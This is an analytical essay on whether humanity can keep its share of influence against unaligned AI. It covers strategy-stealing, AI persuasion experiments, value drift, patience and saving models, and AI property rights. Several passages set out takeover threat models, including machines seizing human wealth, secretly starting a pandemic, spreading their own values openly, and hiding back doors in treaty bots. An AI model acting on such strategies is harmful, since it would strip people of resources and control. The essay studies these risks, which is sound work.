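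Hubinger calls a method of training AI compatible with strategy-stealing if it produces about the same number of bits of optimization for every goal that people might want an AI to pursue. He measures the spread across goals by the standard deviation. A method that gave 20 bits for making money but 10 for leaving the world in a good state would fail badly, because it would find one-in-a-million ways to make money but only one-in-a-thousand ways to do good.

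His example is an AI that tries to do whatever Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, tells it. Pichai wants Google to make money, but presumably he also wants his family to be safe and other people to be happy. If the AI is much better at making money, he might give it a lot of power for that purpose without noticing that his other values will lose out. Competition from companies with similar systems might force him to do so even if he noticed. Christiano has a similar worry about institutions, which might serve easily measured aims better than other aims, though he thinks institutions are still much weaker than the people in them.

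Hubinger's test compares the goals that one kind of AI could serve, so it applies even in a world with a single powerful AI. For the same reason, passing it doesn't protect anyone from rivals. A method that gave 5 bits for every goal would pass perfectly, but its users would still lose to a machine that another method had given 20 bits for paperclips.

### Can an obedient machine plan well enough?

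Wei Dai thought the assumption had a deeper problem, which is that people make mistakes about how to get what they want. An aligned AI that respects those mistakes in deference to people will do much worse than a machine that works directly towards a long-term goal, especially when other machines are ready to exploit the mistakes. In his comments on the post, Dai called this a fundamental tension between deferring to humans and competing with machines that don't.

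Christiano answered that he meant a much broader kind of instruction than Dai supposed, closer to "make me money, and then make sure I stay in control of the company and its profits" than to "start a car company". He thought an instruction to acquire flexible influence that the user could use later would be better still. Dai objected that Christiano had earlier described machines with much narrower aims, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Christiano replied that those machines were only steps in training. The AI that people finally used would learn from an even more capable one, and would know as much as any unaligned AI about which resources were worth having.

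Dai asked what would happen if a user didn't recognise the value of some resource, such as a strategic location or a technology that takes years to develop. Christiano thought that a user who expected other agents' resources to prove more useful would want the AI to gather those instead, even if the user didn't understand why. At worst, an AI that knew nothing about its user's aims could look for a plan that would help with many long-term goals.

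The exchange ended with Dai's example of a chess game against a superhuman opponent. A player may know that the opponent is getting better positions and still be unable to do anything about it except hand every decision to a machine that plays to win.

People care about how they gain influence, so they can't simply leave the methods to their machines and choose only what to do with the winnings. A chess player would lose very little by handing over the decisions, because all that matters in chess is who wins. But someone who refuses to lie or to put strangers in danger has to forbid their AI to do so, and an unaligned machine need not observe such limits. Christiano accepts that strong scruples would break the assumption that humans can copy the machines' strategies, unless the majority could agree to crush anyone without those scruples. He expects the effect to be small because most of what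 people want in the short run is compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources, but he isn't confident about this.

### People are easy to harm and to influence

An AI that works for humans usually has to keep them alive, because they want to live and need time to work out what else they want. An unaligned AI can threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people depend on. The humans' AIs could also make a plague, but threatening an unaligned AI with it wouldn't work because plagues don't hurt machines.

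Christiano notes that this asymmetry could go the other way, since machines need a lot of complicated infrastructure that may be even easier to break. He thinks people could, as a last resort, put themselves in cold storage and have their machines revive them when the danger had passed. Most people would hate this, and he thinks it almost certainly won't be necessary.

Byrnes (2022) is much more pessimistic in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* He argues that good AGIs would often fail to protect people from bad ones, partly because attacking can be easier than defending and people may not trust the good ones enough to let them act. If he is right, 99 human groups with their own laboratories would not be safe from a plague made in a hundredth laboratory. He doubts that better computer security or global coordination would solve the problem.

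A rival can also change people's minds without physically harming them. If an AI is built to do whatever its user wants, anyone who can change what the user wants also controls the AI. Christiano suggests that people could defend themselves by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions. He recognises that they may refuse, because they would lose much more by cutting themselves off from other people than by keeping away from physical danger.

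Another problem arises if some values are easier to spread than others. Christiano, who credits Dai with emphasising this point, imagines that it might be easier to convert people to a simple creed such as "maximize the complexity of the universe" than to anything subtler. People with subtler values can argue just as hard, but they can't simplify their values without giving them up. Christiano thinks this problem matters more than people's physical vulnerability because it could arise before machines become very powerful.

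His reply is only partly reassuring. He welcomes some kinds of argument and accepts that people who have heard better arguments may want different things. But if a machine searched through every possible argument and found one that could make someone devote the future to complexity, he would not assume that the person had learned anything.

### How persuasive are machines now?

AI systems can already out-persuade skilled people in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with a human or an AI who tried to persuade them, and rated the position again. Nobody told them whether the persuader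 was a human or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the human persuaders several advantages. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament players were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 ordinary people. The table shows how much each group changed people's agreement, relative to the comparison group, and how much further the AI moved them.

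| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best players from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The team then tried to help the debaters catch up. In two four-hour sessions, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions and see how well each of their own conversations had gone and what the AI would have written in their place. When the debaters in each round are compared with the AI in the same experiment, its lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Hackenburg and colleagues found no individual layperson or debater whose estimated effect was higher than the AI's.

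When the researchers limited the AI to writing at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It normally wrote about 294 words in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 in a minute and a half. The limits also reduced its checkable factual claims from 37 per conversation to about 12, and the number of claims closely predicted how persuasive each group was.

In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised money over several years. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

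When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. Both effects on giving were also too small to detect after about four and a half months. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up, which matters especially for machines that people talk to every day. The participants had also volunteered to chat with strangers online, so the results may not carry over to people who avoid such conversations or who trust whoever is talking to them.

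These results are less worrying for the strategy-stealing assumption than they first appear. They show that unaided humans can't match a machine in this kind of contest, but humans with their own AI could write just as quickly. A political party facing a rival's chatbot, for example, could deploy one too. The experiments didn't test whether AI makes simple values easier to spread than complicated ones, since all ten issues were ordinary policy questions.

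However, two of the findings point to advantages that might be hard to copy. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and that people mostly couldn't tell them apart, so someone willing to invent facts has more useful claims to choose from than someone who sticks to the truth. The companies that build these systems can also decide which positions their AI will argue for, which would give them an advantage even if everyone could use the same systems.

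### Changing what people want, openly

Katja Grace argues in *Partial value takeover without world takeover* that an AI with unusual aims might use this ability without hiding anything. She thinks that any AI at least as capable as she is, but not capable enough to take over the world, would usually do better to promote its aims now. People often imagine that it would instead pretend to have normal values until it was strong enough to seize power. If the AI wanted to see red vertical stripes near the letter X, it could design an attractive flag or start a slang word. If it already talked to billions of people every day, it could mention its values directly or subtly take them for granted.

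Grace also questions the idea that only total control is worth having. She suggests that taking over 1% of the world might be worth about 1% of the future in expectation. An agent with a small share may well lose it eventually. But if somebody ends up with everything, the agent with the small share has some chance of being the winner, and Grace isn't sure whether that chance is above or below 1%. She says she hasn't worked this idea through in detail.

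This kind of influence would not show up in the human share. If a machine persuades people to want stripes, the resources they spend on stripes serve something humans want, so the human share stays at 99% while more of the world goes to the machine's project. Grace isn't certain this would be bad. If people enjoy sending each other messages and the symbols they use gradually come to please a machine as well, both sides may gain. She is more worried that, through such influence, people could lose nearly everything they now value, long before any machine could take over.

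### Threats, risks and alliances

Taylor's theorem also assumes that the total to be shared is fixed. Finnveden pointed out in a comment on Christiano's post that this isn't true in the real world, because agents can destroy things. In Christiano's example, 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The other 99% can't gain by copying them, because a hundred groups can't each get half of the world.

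Whether to give in depends on how likely the minority is to carry out its threat. Humans who refuse keep 99% if the threat is a bluff and nothing if it isn't, while humans who agree keep 50%. If they only want the largest expected share, they should refuse unless they think the threat is at least 49.5% likely to be real. A machine that cares little whether the world survives can much more easily convince them that it is. Giving in may also encourage more threats. Christiano has no firm opinion on how serious this problem is, but says he can imagine it being a big deal.

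Machines that don't mind losing the world can also take risks that others won't. Humans may be able to copy this strategy, but doing so could be disastrous. For example, a technology might make its user much richer but have a 1% chance of killing everyone. If one reckless machine uses it, the world has a 99% chance of surviving. If 99 human groups copy the machine and the risks are independent, that chance falls to about 37%.

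Christiano doesn't think recklessness is a major problem, because it seems much easier to kill everyone on purpose than by accident. Fewer people are trying to do it on purpose, but he thinks there are enough of them to make deliberate attacks the bigger danger. He adds that this depends on technology and that he could easily be wrong. Dai observes that some people might want to end all life to end suffering, and could build machines to do it. Christiano agrees that people who want an empty universe have an advantage.

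Finally, machines may find it easier to work together. Two machines whose goals can be written down exactly could agree on a precise compromise and both pursue it. People who don't yet know what they want can't do this, so they have to agree on how to govern whatever they gain together. A few machines might then form a very efficient alliance while the humans failed to form 99 others like it.

Christiano thinks people have reasonable ways around this. They could divide what they gain fairly and decide later how to use it, or let members vote to block certain uses. They could also hold a lottery. If 99 groups with 1% each pool everything and draw a winner, each group's expected share is still 1%, and the winner can act without coordinating with the others. To make this less brutal, the groups could bargain before the draw over how the winner would use the prize. He expects such arrangements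 to work best among people who trust one another and want fairly similar things. Dai was less optimistic, and cited Hanson's view that governance is hard.

A human majority that could cooperate well would often not need to copy a minority's harmful strategy because, as Christiano points out, it could stop the minority from using it. It might ban the reckless technology, for instance, or forbid anyone to build machines that make threats. But a ban works only if nearly all the human groups enforce it, including those that would profit from ignoring violations.

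## What happens if machines save more than people do?

Humans who copy a machine's investments will earn the same returns, but they will keep pace only if they also reinvest as much. Most people want to spend a good part of what they have on themselves and their families. A machine that cares only about the distant future has no reason to spend anything before then beyond what it needs to keep running. The argument for why this difference matters comes from Christiano's 2013 essay *Why might the future be good?*, which offers it as a reason for optimism.

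### Why selection might favour patience

Christiano argues that if each generation could choose the values of the next, evolution would favour patience. Patient investors end up richer than impatient ones. People who care more about the future may have more children to influence it. In politics, people who care what government looks like in a hundred years will use their influence on that, while others use theirs to win today. In each case, people with short horizons give up later influence for something they want more, and people with long horizons gain it. Christiano expects that, if selection works efficiently, the most influential people in a thousand years will be those who care today about what happens then.

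Christiano gives two reasons why history doesn't look like this. People and organisations pass on their values unreliably, and animals, including people, seldom work backwards from a distant goal. They follow drives that happen to make them multiply and gather resources. Similarly, organisations that value growth for its own sake grow easily, while those that want growth as a means to something else find it hard to expand without compromising their aims. Machines that plan well and choose their successors' values would remove both obstacles.

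A reader asked why we should expect humans to build such systems in time and give them human values. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence, and that he hadn't addressed this. He thought people would probably handle it, with between 50% and 90% confidence. This is a large concession, because his argument doesn't require the patient agents to be human.

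### The most patient household

Economists had reached a similar conclusion about households long before. In 1928 Frank Ramsey conjectured that society would divide into two classes, with the most patient households owning all the capital. Becker (1980) confirmed this for a model with separate time periods in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*. Hayashi (2020) explains that the outcome doesn't depend on what the households earn or how much capital they start with.

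Let β be the weight a household gives to next year's welfare relative to this year's, and let r be the yearly return on capital. The household adds to its capital when β(1 + r) is greater than 1 and runs it down when β(1 + r) is less than 1. Suppose one household has a β of 0.97 and another has a β of 0.95. Both save at a return of 10%, but the return falls as capital accumulates, because each extra building or machine adds less than the last. The lower-β household starts to run down its capital when the return drops below about 5.3%. The other keeps saving until the return reaches about 3.1%, then holds its capital steady. At that return, the lower-β household keeps selling its capital until it has none left, even if it started with 99% of the total.

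In Becker's model, the household without capital can still live on its wages. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, put capital's share of national income in rich countries at between 20% and 40% for most of history. Saving by the rich has tended to raise wages, because it gives each worker more equipment to work with. Trammell and Patel use this point to argue against the economist Thomas Piketty's view that inherited wealth has always tended to concentrate, but they think he will be right once machines can do all the work. The return on capital then no longer has to fall as capital accumulates, and all income goes to owners of capital. An impatient household in such an economy need not run out of capital, and can grow richer forever while its share of total wealth shrinks towards zero.

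### Conditions for the result

The most patient household ends up with all the capital only if it and its heirs stay patient. Trammell and Patel report that the rich save a larger share of their income than the poor, right up to the top of the income distribution, which suggests that people don't become less patient as they get richer. If they did, several households could go on holding capital. A steep enough tax on large fortunes would also keep one household from ending up with everything.

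Returns matter as much as spending, since wealth grows by the difference between them. A clever investor who earns 7% and spends 5% of her wealth each year grows 2% richer, while a duller one who earns 5% and spends 1% grows 4% richer. According to economic theory, evolution should favour patient people even over smart ones, so *Evolution of Impatience* (2015) treats it as a puzzle that people are so often impatient. But the clever investor's wealth would grow faster if her extra returns exceeded her extra spending.

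Not everyone can buy the best assets. In the model of *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), ordinary households can buy shares on the stock market but not in private AI companies. Each leap in AI raises total consumption and lowers the households' share of it, and the leaps can recur. If each leap tripled total consumption and halved the households' share, their own consumption would rise by 50% each time, but seven leaps would reduce their share from 99% to below 1%. Saving more would help only partly, because they can't buy the fastest-growing assets. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms' share of all corporate capital in the United States has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

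A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* went further in a comment on their essay. He argued that rapid change creates new kinds of capital, and that machines would know better than human owners which kinds to buy. He expected the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero. If he is right, that share would shrink even if humans were as patient as the machines.

Bad luck can also ruin a patient investor. Trammell and Patel point out that if everybody saves at the same rate and can buy the same assets, those who roughly follow the *Kelly rule*, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, eventually own almost everything. For a bet that doubles the stake with 60% probability and loses it otherwise, the Kelly rule is to stake a fifth of one's wealth every time, which typically yields growth of about 2% a round. Staking everything gives the highest expected wealth, but only one such gambler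 in 27,000 has anything left after 20 rounds. A machine that values twice as many paperclips exactly twice as much would stake everything. Most such machines would ruin themselves, though a rare winner would own a million times what it started with.

### If the difference happens once

In the earlier example, humans hold 99 units of resources and unaligned machines hold 1. Suppose the machines invest their whole unit in the long-run future, while humans invest a tenth of theirs and spend the rest on living well now. Humans then have 9.9 units invested, and the machines' 1 unit is about 9% of the total of 10.9. If both investments grow at the same rate, the machines keep their 9% share.

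In general, if humans set aside a fraction p, the machines' share becomes 1/(1 + 99p), which reaches half only if humans set aside about 1% of what they have. The 89.1 units that humans spend buy things they want, so humans are exchanging influence over the future for a better present. That exchange may be good for the people who make it but bad for anyone who cares about the future and has no say in the decision.

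A limited period of saving could have permanent effects if shares froze at the end of it. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models an economy in which a household's relative wealth when transformative AI arrives determines its share of all AI labour from then on, so each household has a reason to save heavily beforehand. But the model assumes that all households start with the same wealth and beliefs, so they all save the same amount and nobody's share changes. If machines already owned property when shares froze, they would get a larger share if people had saved less.

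### If the difference never ends

Now suppose that humans spend 2% of their wealth every year and machines spend 0.5%, and that everyone earns the same return r. Human wealth H and machine wealth M change as follows:

dH/dt = (r − 0.02)H

dM/dt = (r − 0.005)M

The return cancels out, so the ratio H/M shrinks by 1.5% a year. After t years the ratio is 99e^(−0.015t). It reaches 1 after ln(99)/0.015 years, or about 306 years.

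| Years | Human share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 100 | 96% |
| 200 | 83% |
| 306 | 50% |
| 400 | 20% |
| 500 | 5% |
| 613 | 1% |

Humans lose only about 3 points in the first century, so the shares might look stable. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Robin Hanson similarly argues that a firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will almost certainly survive the next year but is much less likely to stay profitable for decades.

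The rate of return doesn't affect the shares of wealth held by people and machines, but it does affect how rich people are as their share shrinks. With a 5% return, human wealth grows by 3% a year and is nearly 10,000 times its original size when the machines' wealth catches up. With a 1% return, people have used up 95% of their original wealth by that point.

These results assume that people and machines each spend a fixed percentage of their wealth. With a 5% return, people who spend 2% of their wealth a year spend 40% of their income, and machines that spend 0.5% spend 10%. If both kept spending those fractions of income and the return rose to 30%, people would spend 12% of their wealth a year and machines 3%. The gap would be 9 percentage points instead of 1.5, and the machines' wealth would equal people's in about 51 years.

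People might instead stop raising their spending once they have enough. Suppose they keep spending 1.98 units a year, which is 2% of their original 99. At a return of 5%, 39.6 units would fund this forever. The other 59.4 could grow as fast as the machines' single unit, even if the machines spent nothing. The machines' share would then rise from 1% to about 1.7% and stop. Permanently higher human spending would therefore have the same long-run effect on shares as a single payment of 39.6 units, unless that spending kept growing along with human wealth.

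Averages also hide differences in how much people save. Suppose the owners of 9.9 of the 99 human units spend 0.5% a year, as the machines do, and the owners of the other 89.1 spend 2%. The machines gain on the spenders but not on the frugal group, so their share climbs towards 9% and stays there, just as it did when humans made a single choice to invest a tenth. As in Becker's model, the long-run result depends on the most patient humans and hardly at all on the average person. But even a small difference would matter eventually. If the frugal group spent 0.6% a year, the machines would catch up with it in about 2,300 years.

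### What do patient people want?

A frugal tenth could keep the human share above 90%, but nearly all of that share would eventually serve that tenth's values. Christiano was content with this because he thought people's long-term preferences were mostly decent. He guessed that a future shaped by a mixture of those preferences might be ten times worse than one shaped by his own values, but probably not a thousand times worse.

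Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, splits the argument into three premises and attacks them all. First, people who care about the long run will have disproportionate influence on it. Second, their values are close to Christiano's. Third, a future shaped by people with such values will be good. Crawford models the spread of values with the *replicator equation*:

dx_i/dt = x_i(f_i − f̄)

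Here x_i is the fraction of the population in group i, f_i is the rate at which the group spreads, and f̄ is the population's average rate. A group's share grows when it spreads faster than average. The same equation describes the savers and spenders above if x_i is a group's share of wealth and f_i is the rate at which its wealth grows.

If a group that shares Christiano's concern for the future starts with 1% of the population and spreads at a rate of 1.5 a year while everyone else spreads at 1, it has 60% after ten years. With a rate of 1.1 it needs about 17 years to reach even 5%. (Crawford gives seven, but that doesn't fit his equation.)

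Crawford then adds fanatics, who care just as much about the future but want something Christiano would hate. They start with 0.2% and spread at a rate of 1.8. The decent group rises to just over 20%, then shrinks as the fanatics overtake it, and is back to about 1% by the twentieth year. He admits that no fanatical group is likely to keep this advantage permanently. In another example, ten fanatical groups take turns spreading at a rate of 2 and fall back to 0.8 the rest of the time. Each averages 0.92, so a group that spreads at a steady 1.5 outgrows them all.

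Crawford concludes that nobody has a principled way to estimate whether careful altruists or fanatics will do better over the long run. Altruism might appeal to more people, and altruists may adopt new technology sooner, reason better and cooperate more easily. But he argues that fanatical movements have spread fastest in times of fear, citing Nazism and Maoism among other examples, and that fanatics hesitate less about using technology to impose their views. They can also seize power without many followers.

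An unaligned machine would be a fanatic in Crawford's sense, since it might plan for the distant future while wanting something that no human values. It wouldn't need to convert anyone. Selection for patience gives humans no advantage over such a machine, and it works against them if they are less patient on average.

Crawford's attack on the first premise is weaker. He argues that people who care about the future have more reason to avoid drastic action, because they worry about consequences and know they might be wrong about what is good. Someone with short-term aims may feel no such restraint and still change the future, as Donald Trump might have done by withdrawing the United States from the Paris climate agreement. That is true, but avoiding drastic action doesn't stop anyone from saving, so over centuries the cautious could still end up with most of the wealth. Crawford does show that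 someone else might do something irreversible first.

He disputes the third premise, arguing that even people with good values and complete control might build machines that don't share their values, or might preserve values they would have rejected after more thought.

### How seldom long-range plans have paid

If people could gain a large share of the world's wealth by saving patiently, someone should have done it by now. A fortune that grows two percentage points a year faster than the world's wealth multiplies its share by 10,000 in about 460 years. A family that owned a millionth of the world's wealth in the 1560s could own 1% of it today, but no family is known to own that much.

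In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson notes that investment returns have long stayed well above economic growth rates. This suggests that few people or groups are saving for the distant future, because anyone who did could buy influence over it cheaply. That is puzzling, because competition has spent billions of years rewarding organisms and cultures for shaping the future, and one might expect them to be good at it by now. A person has to worry about dying and about what heirs will do with the money, but nations, religions and cities can last much longer, so Hanson finds it stranger that they don't save more.

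Hanson also points to the poor record of big, slow projects. The world spends 8% of its output on projects that cost over a billion dollars each, and these tend to run late, go over budget and deliver less than promised. But a long-term investor can own a little of everything and wait, without having to run such projects or predict which ones will succeed. Hanson adds that futurists are bad at predicting important events even a few decades ahead, but evidence on this is scarce. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found only a few systematic checks of old forecasts, all with serious limitations.

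There is also little evidence on how long fortunes last. Hanson cites the old pattern of "rags to riches to rags in three generations", but gives no figures. Trammell and Patel agree that heirs have periodically squandered family fortunes. They also report that about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived as long as they expected, so many inheritances were unplanned.

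The law has also made it hard to control what heirs do with an estate. A *fee tail* kept an estate in the family by preventing each heir from selling it, but most Western countries abolished fee tails one or two centuries ago. Family trusts can now do something similar, and Trammell and Patel say they have become easier to set up. Universities have done better than families, at least recently. Piketty found that America's largest endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and that larger endowments earned higher returns. But his finding covers only thirty years and only institutions that had already survived.

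Hanson offers three explanations for the lack of saving. The first is that children share only half of a parent's genes, so people may have evolved to value the next generation's resources half as much as their own. If a generation lasts 25 years, that is a discount of about 2.8% a year. The second is that people are so bad at making long-term plans, and so tempted to steal from them, that groups learned not to rely on accumulated wealth. They invested in converts, children and war instead, because agents find those gains harder to mismanage or steal. The third, which Hanson favours, is that cultures are still learning how to serve the long run. They have found ways to do it in a few areas, such as winning converts, but have no general method yet.

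So Hanson, like Christiano, expects the patient to win in the end. In *Long Views Are Coming*, he argues that if competition lasts long enough, it should produce groups that care about the distant future and can plan for it. These groups should eventually dominate, though he doesn't say that they will be human. In *Abstract Views Are Coming*, he calls the start of this period "Long View Day" and welcomes it because the future would no longer be neglected.

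### Which case fits machines?

Not all machines will be patient. A machine built to raise this quarter's profits has no more reason to save for the year 5000 than most people do. But machines with long horizons would gain influence relative to the others for the same reason that they would gain it relative to people. Over several centuries, the competition for influence would be between the most patient machines and the most patient humans.

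Humans are at a disadvantage in saving because they die. *Evolution of Impatience* points out that even a very patient person behaves impatiently if they may not live until tomorrow. In the simplest models of saving, the fraction of their wealth that people spend each year equals the rate at which they discount the future, which includes their risk of death. Someone who would otherwise spend 0.5% a year, but who has a 1.5% chance of dying each year and no interest in heirs, would spend 2%. The 306-year example uses these two spending rates, so mortality alone could produce a gap of that size. A machine with backup copies in several places has much less reason to spend early.

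However, human savings can outlive their owners. Trammell and Patel expect people to try harder to restrict what their heirs can spend once a squandered fortune becomes impossible to rebuild, and they think AI agents may be much easier to commit to a policy than people are. An owner could tell an aligned AI to spend 0.5% of a fortune a year and reinvest the rest indefinitely. Few owners would have to do this. If those who did held a tenth of human wealth, the machines would end up with 9% of all wealth, and if they held a hundredth, with about half. A lasting difference in saving between the average human and the average machine would then reduce the human share no more than if people spent most of their wealth once.

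If treaties or settled borders fixed everyone's share after 50 years, a gap of 1.5 points would have raised the machines' share only from 1% to about 2%. The danger comes from a gap that lasts for centuries when no human owners are as patient as the machines.

Laws could accidentally make people save less than machines. American foundations, which include some of the most patient human owners, generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets every year. Trammell and Patel consider this rule easy to get round and expect it to matter little when returns are many times higher than 5%, but even then a foundation that obeyed it could grow while its share of wealth shrank. If foundations spent 5% a year, machines went on spending 0.5%, and both earned the same return, the ratio of foundations' wealth to machines' wealth would fall by 4.5% a year, however high the return. A lead of 99 to 1 would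 be gone in about 102 years.

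## Would machines respect human property?

Patient owners can keep up with machines only if nobody takes what they have saved, which Christiano's model and the models of saving all assume. But if machines did all the work, human owners would be *rentiers*, living on what they own and producing nothing. They might hold 99% of the world's wealth while machines ran the factories, and probably the police and the armies too. The machines would have to keep handing over most of what they made to people they no longer needed.

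Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that machines would respect human property out of self-interest, provided they owned property themselves. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. In February 2026 Daniel Filan pressed him on the argument in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of Filan's podcast AXRP. Assadi would give property rights to machines whose goals stay much the same from one situation to the next, but not to present systems. These machines could earn wages, refuse work, sign contracts and own land, shares or bonds. Humans could own almost anything except the machines.

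### Why robbery might not pay

Assadi starts with Alaska, where property, excluding federal property, is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because taking Alaskans' property would make everyone else wonder whether theirs was next. Someone who expects to lose a restaurant tomorrow may not clean its floors today, so even people whose own property was safe would find less to buy.

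He expects the same fear to restrain machines. In his view, secure property is a *focal point*, an arrangement people keep to because they expect others to. It doesn't require machines to like humans, share their values or have any use for their work.

Assadi's main evidence is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921 that nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned crops. He says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation can't account for all of this.

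Even the prospect of a collapse on that scale might not protect owners who hold nearly everything. Suppose humans own a fraction h of all wealth, and machines seize it in an upheaval that destroys a fraction L of the total. The machines' wealth goes from 1 − h to 1 − L, so as a group they gain whenever h is greater than L. If humans own 99% and the upheaval destroys 80%, the machines go from 1% of the original total to 20%. If humans own 10%, the machines gain only when the upheaval destroys less than 10%.

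Assadi's deterrent therefore protects a small human share much better than a large one, and the added fear of being next is too weak to change that. If humans own 1% of the wealth, a machine that sees even a 2% chance of losing everything later would do better to leave them alone, but if they own 99%, the same machine could accept a very high chance of being robbed later. With that much wealth, humans could presumably defend themselves in other ways, at least at first.

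Matthew Barnett, who also favours legal rights for AI systems, puts more weight on what machines could gain by trading. A machine of roughly human ability that wants paperclips risks being switched off if it steals. If it can work and own things, it can buy paperclips instead. Barnett accepts that humans would become easier to attack as machines grew stronger, but he thinks machines would also have less reason to attack, because humans would no longer stand in their way. That may be true if machines would attack only to remove a threat, but it is less convincing if humans still own a lot, because machines could gain much by robbing a rich group too weak to resist.

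Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a related argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that present law traps humans and capable machines in a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each side does best by disabling or destroying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They argue that giving machines the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm would let the two sides make many small trades, each of which would give both sides something to lose. Assadi points out that this argument assumes machines will want to buy human labour, whereas his own is meant to work even if they don't.

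### Could machines agree to rob only humans?

Machines could protect property among themselves and leave humans out. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that humans never respected the property of dodos and often didn't respect the property of people from other cultures. A rule that protected only machines would remove each machine's fear of losing its own property next, as long as they all trusted that the rule would continue to cover every machine.

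Assadi doubts that machines would rob humans. He imagines three kinds of machine, A, B and C, in increasing order of ability. Humans produce nothing, so the machines decide to rob them. The A machines still work, but they can see that one day they will be obsolete too, with savings and nothing to sell. A rule that the useless may be robbed would then apply to them. Assadi adds that machines might want to retire and enjoy their wealth, though he doesn't rest the argument on this.

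Filan asked about a case where the strongest machines never expect to become obsolete. In this case, they do 60% of the work, weaker machines do 40% and humans do none. Assadi replied that if the strongest machines robbed humans, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages. Filan objected that the strongest could kill the weaker machines and use their computers to run copies of themselves. Assadi thought the weaker ones could threaten to destroy those computers first, and that small, cheap machines might always be best for simple jobs. Neither claimed to know how hard the computers would be to protect.

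The need for obsolescence is a problem for the larger argument about stable shares. The case for lasting values is strongest once technology has stopped changing, but that is also when machines would have least reason to fear being overtaken. Assadi suggests that ways of organising companies, or even fashions, might keep changing and put different machines out of work, though he calls this speculative. He also asks why humans couldn't avoid obsolescence through upgrades if machines could. Filan answers that engineers can design machines to be easy to upgrade, whereas nobody designed the human brain that way.

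Machines might also be very good at making deals. Assadi says that even rational parties fail to agree when they hide information from one another or can't bind themselves to keep a promise, and he expects machines to have both problems. Neural networks are hard to inspect, even for the machines that run on them. The parties could jointly design a "treaty bot" to enforce an agreement, but one side might hide a back door in it. These doubts also apply to the AGI-enforced treaties that MacAskill thinks could make a division of power permanent. Humans can't rely on such treaties to secure their own share unless the treaties work, and in that case machines could use one to guarantee each other's property and exclude humans.

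None of this would matter to a single dominant machine, which would have no other machines to frighten and no economy it needed to preserve. Assadi accepts that property rights would be little help in that case. In his essay, he puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own software, at 5–10%. He expects slower progress, during which machines that are better than people at some tasks and worse at others get used to human law.

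A rule against seizing human property can also break down by accident. Filan imagined that each AI had a 0.5% chance of seizing some even though it was unwise, and that once one did, the others would have less reason to hold back. If the chances are independent, a breakdown is about as likely as not with 140 such AIs. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning", and hoped that machines would police one another to protect the system.

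### Is respect for law a human habit?

Critics of Barnett's proposal think it relies on a peculiarity of human psychology. Most people never try to work out how to get away with theft or murder. They want to fit in, and they punish those who break the rules even when they lose something by doing so. Police forces and courts work because most of the people in them feel the same way. If every judge, officer and taxpayer constantly looked for a safe way to cheat, the same laws might not work.

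A machine that cared only about results might also find crimes that leave the property system intact. For example, it could keep respecting everyone's property rights but secretly start a pandemic that killed its human business partners. Because the crime was secret, other machines would not learn that they might be the next victims.

Barnett replies that people mostly avoid such schemes because they tend to fail. Cheating spreads when it works, as it did among students when ChatGPT appeared, and institutions then have to adapt. He thinks people invented property and contracts by trial and error, and that machines facing similar problems would have similar reasons to keep them.

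Assadi offers some anthropological support for this. Hunter-gatherers have little private property and expect a skilled hunter to share his kill. If he refuses, they may ridicule, shun or eventually murder him. So the desire for secure private property can't be a fixed human instinct. But the example also suggests that people will enforce whatever norm they grow up with, sometimes violently, a trait the critics think machines may lack.

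### What happened to weaker owners

Strong groups have often robbed weak ones, but Assadi thinks people exaggerate how often the strong took everything. Spain gave the Aztec royal family noble titles, and some Indian princes kept their lands until 1948, after British rule had ended. According to a story Assadi tells, the Mongols planned to turn China into pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax it instead.

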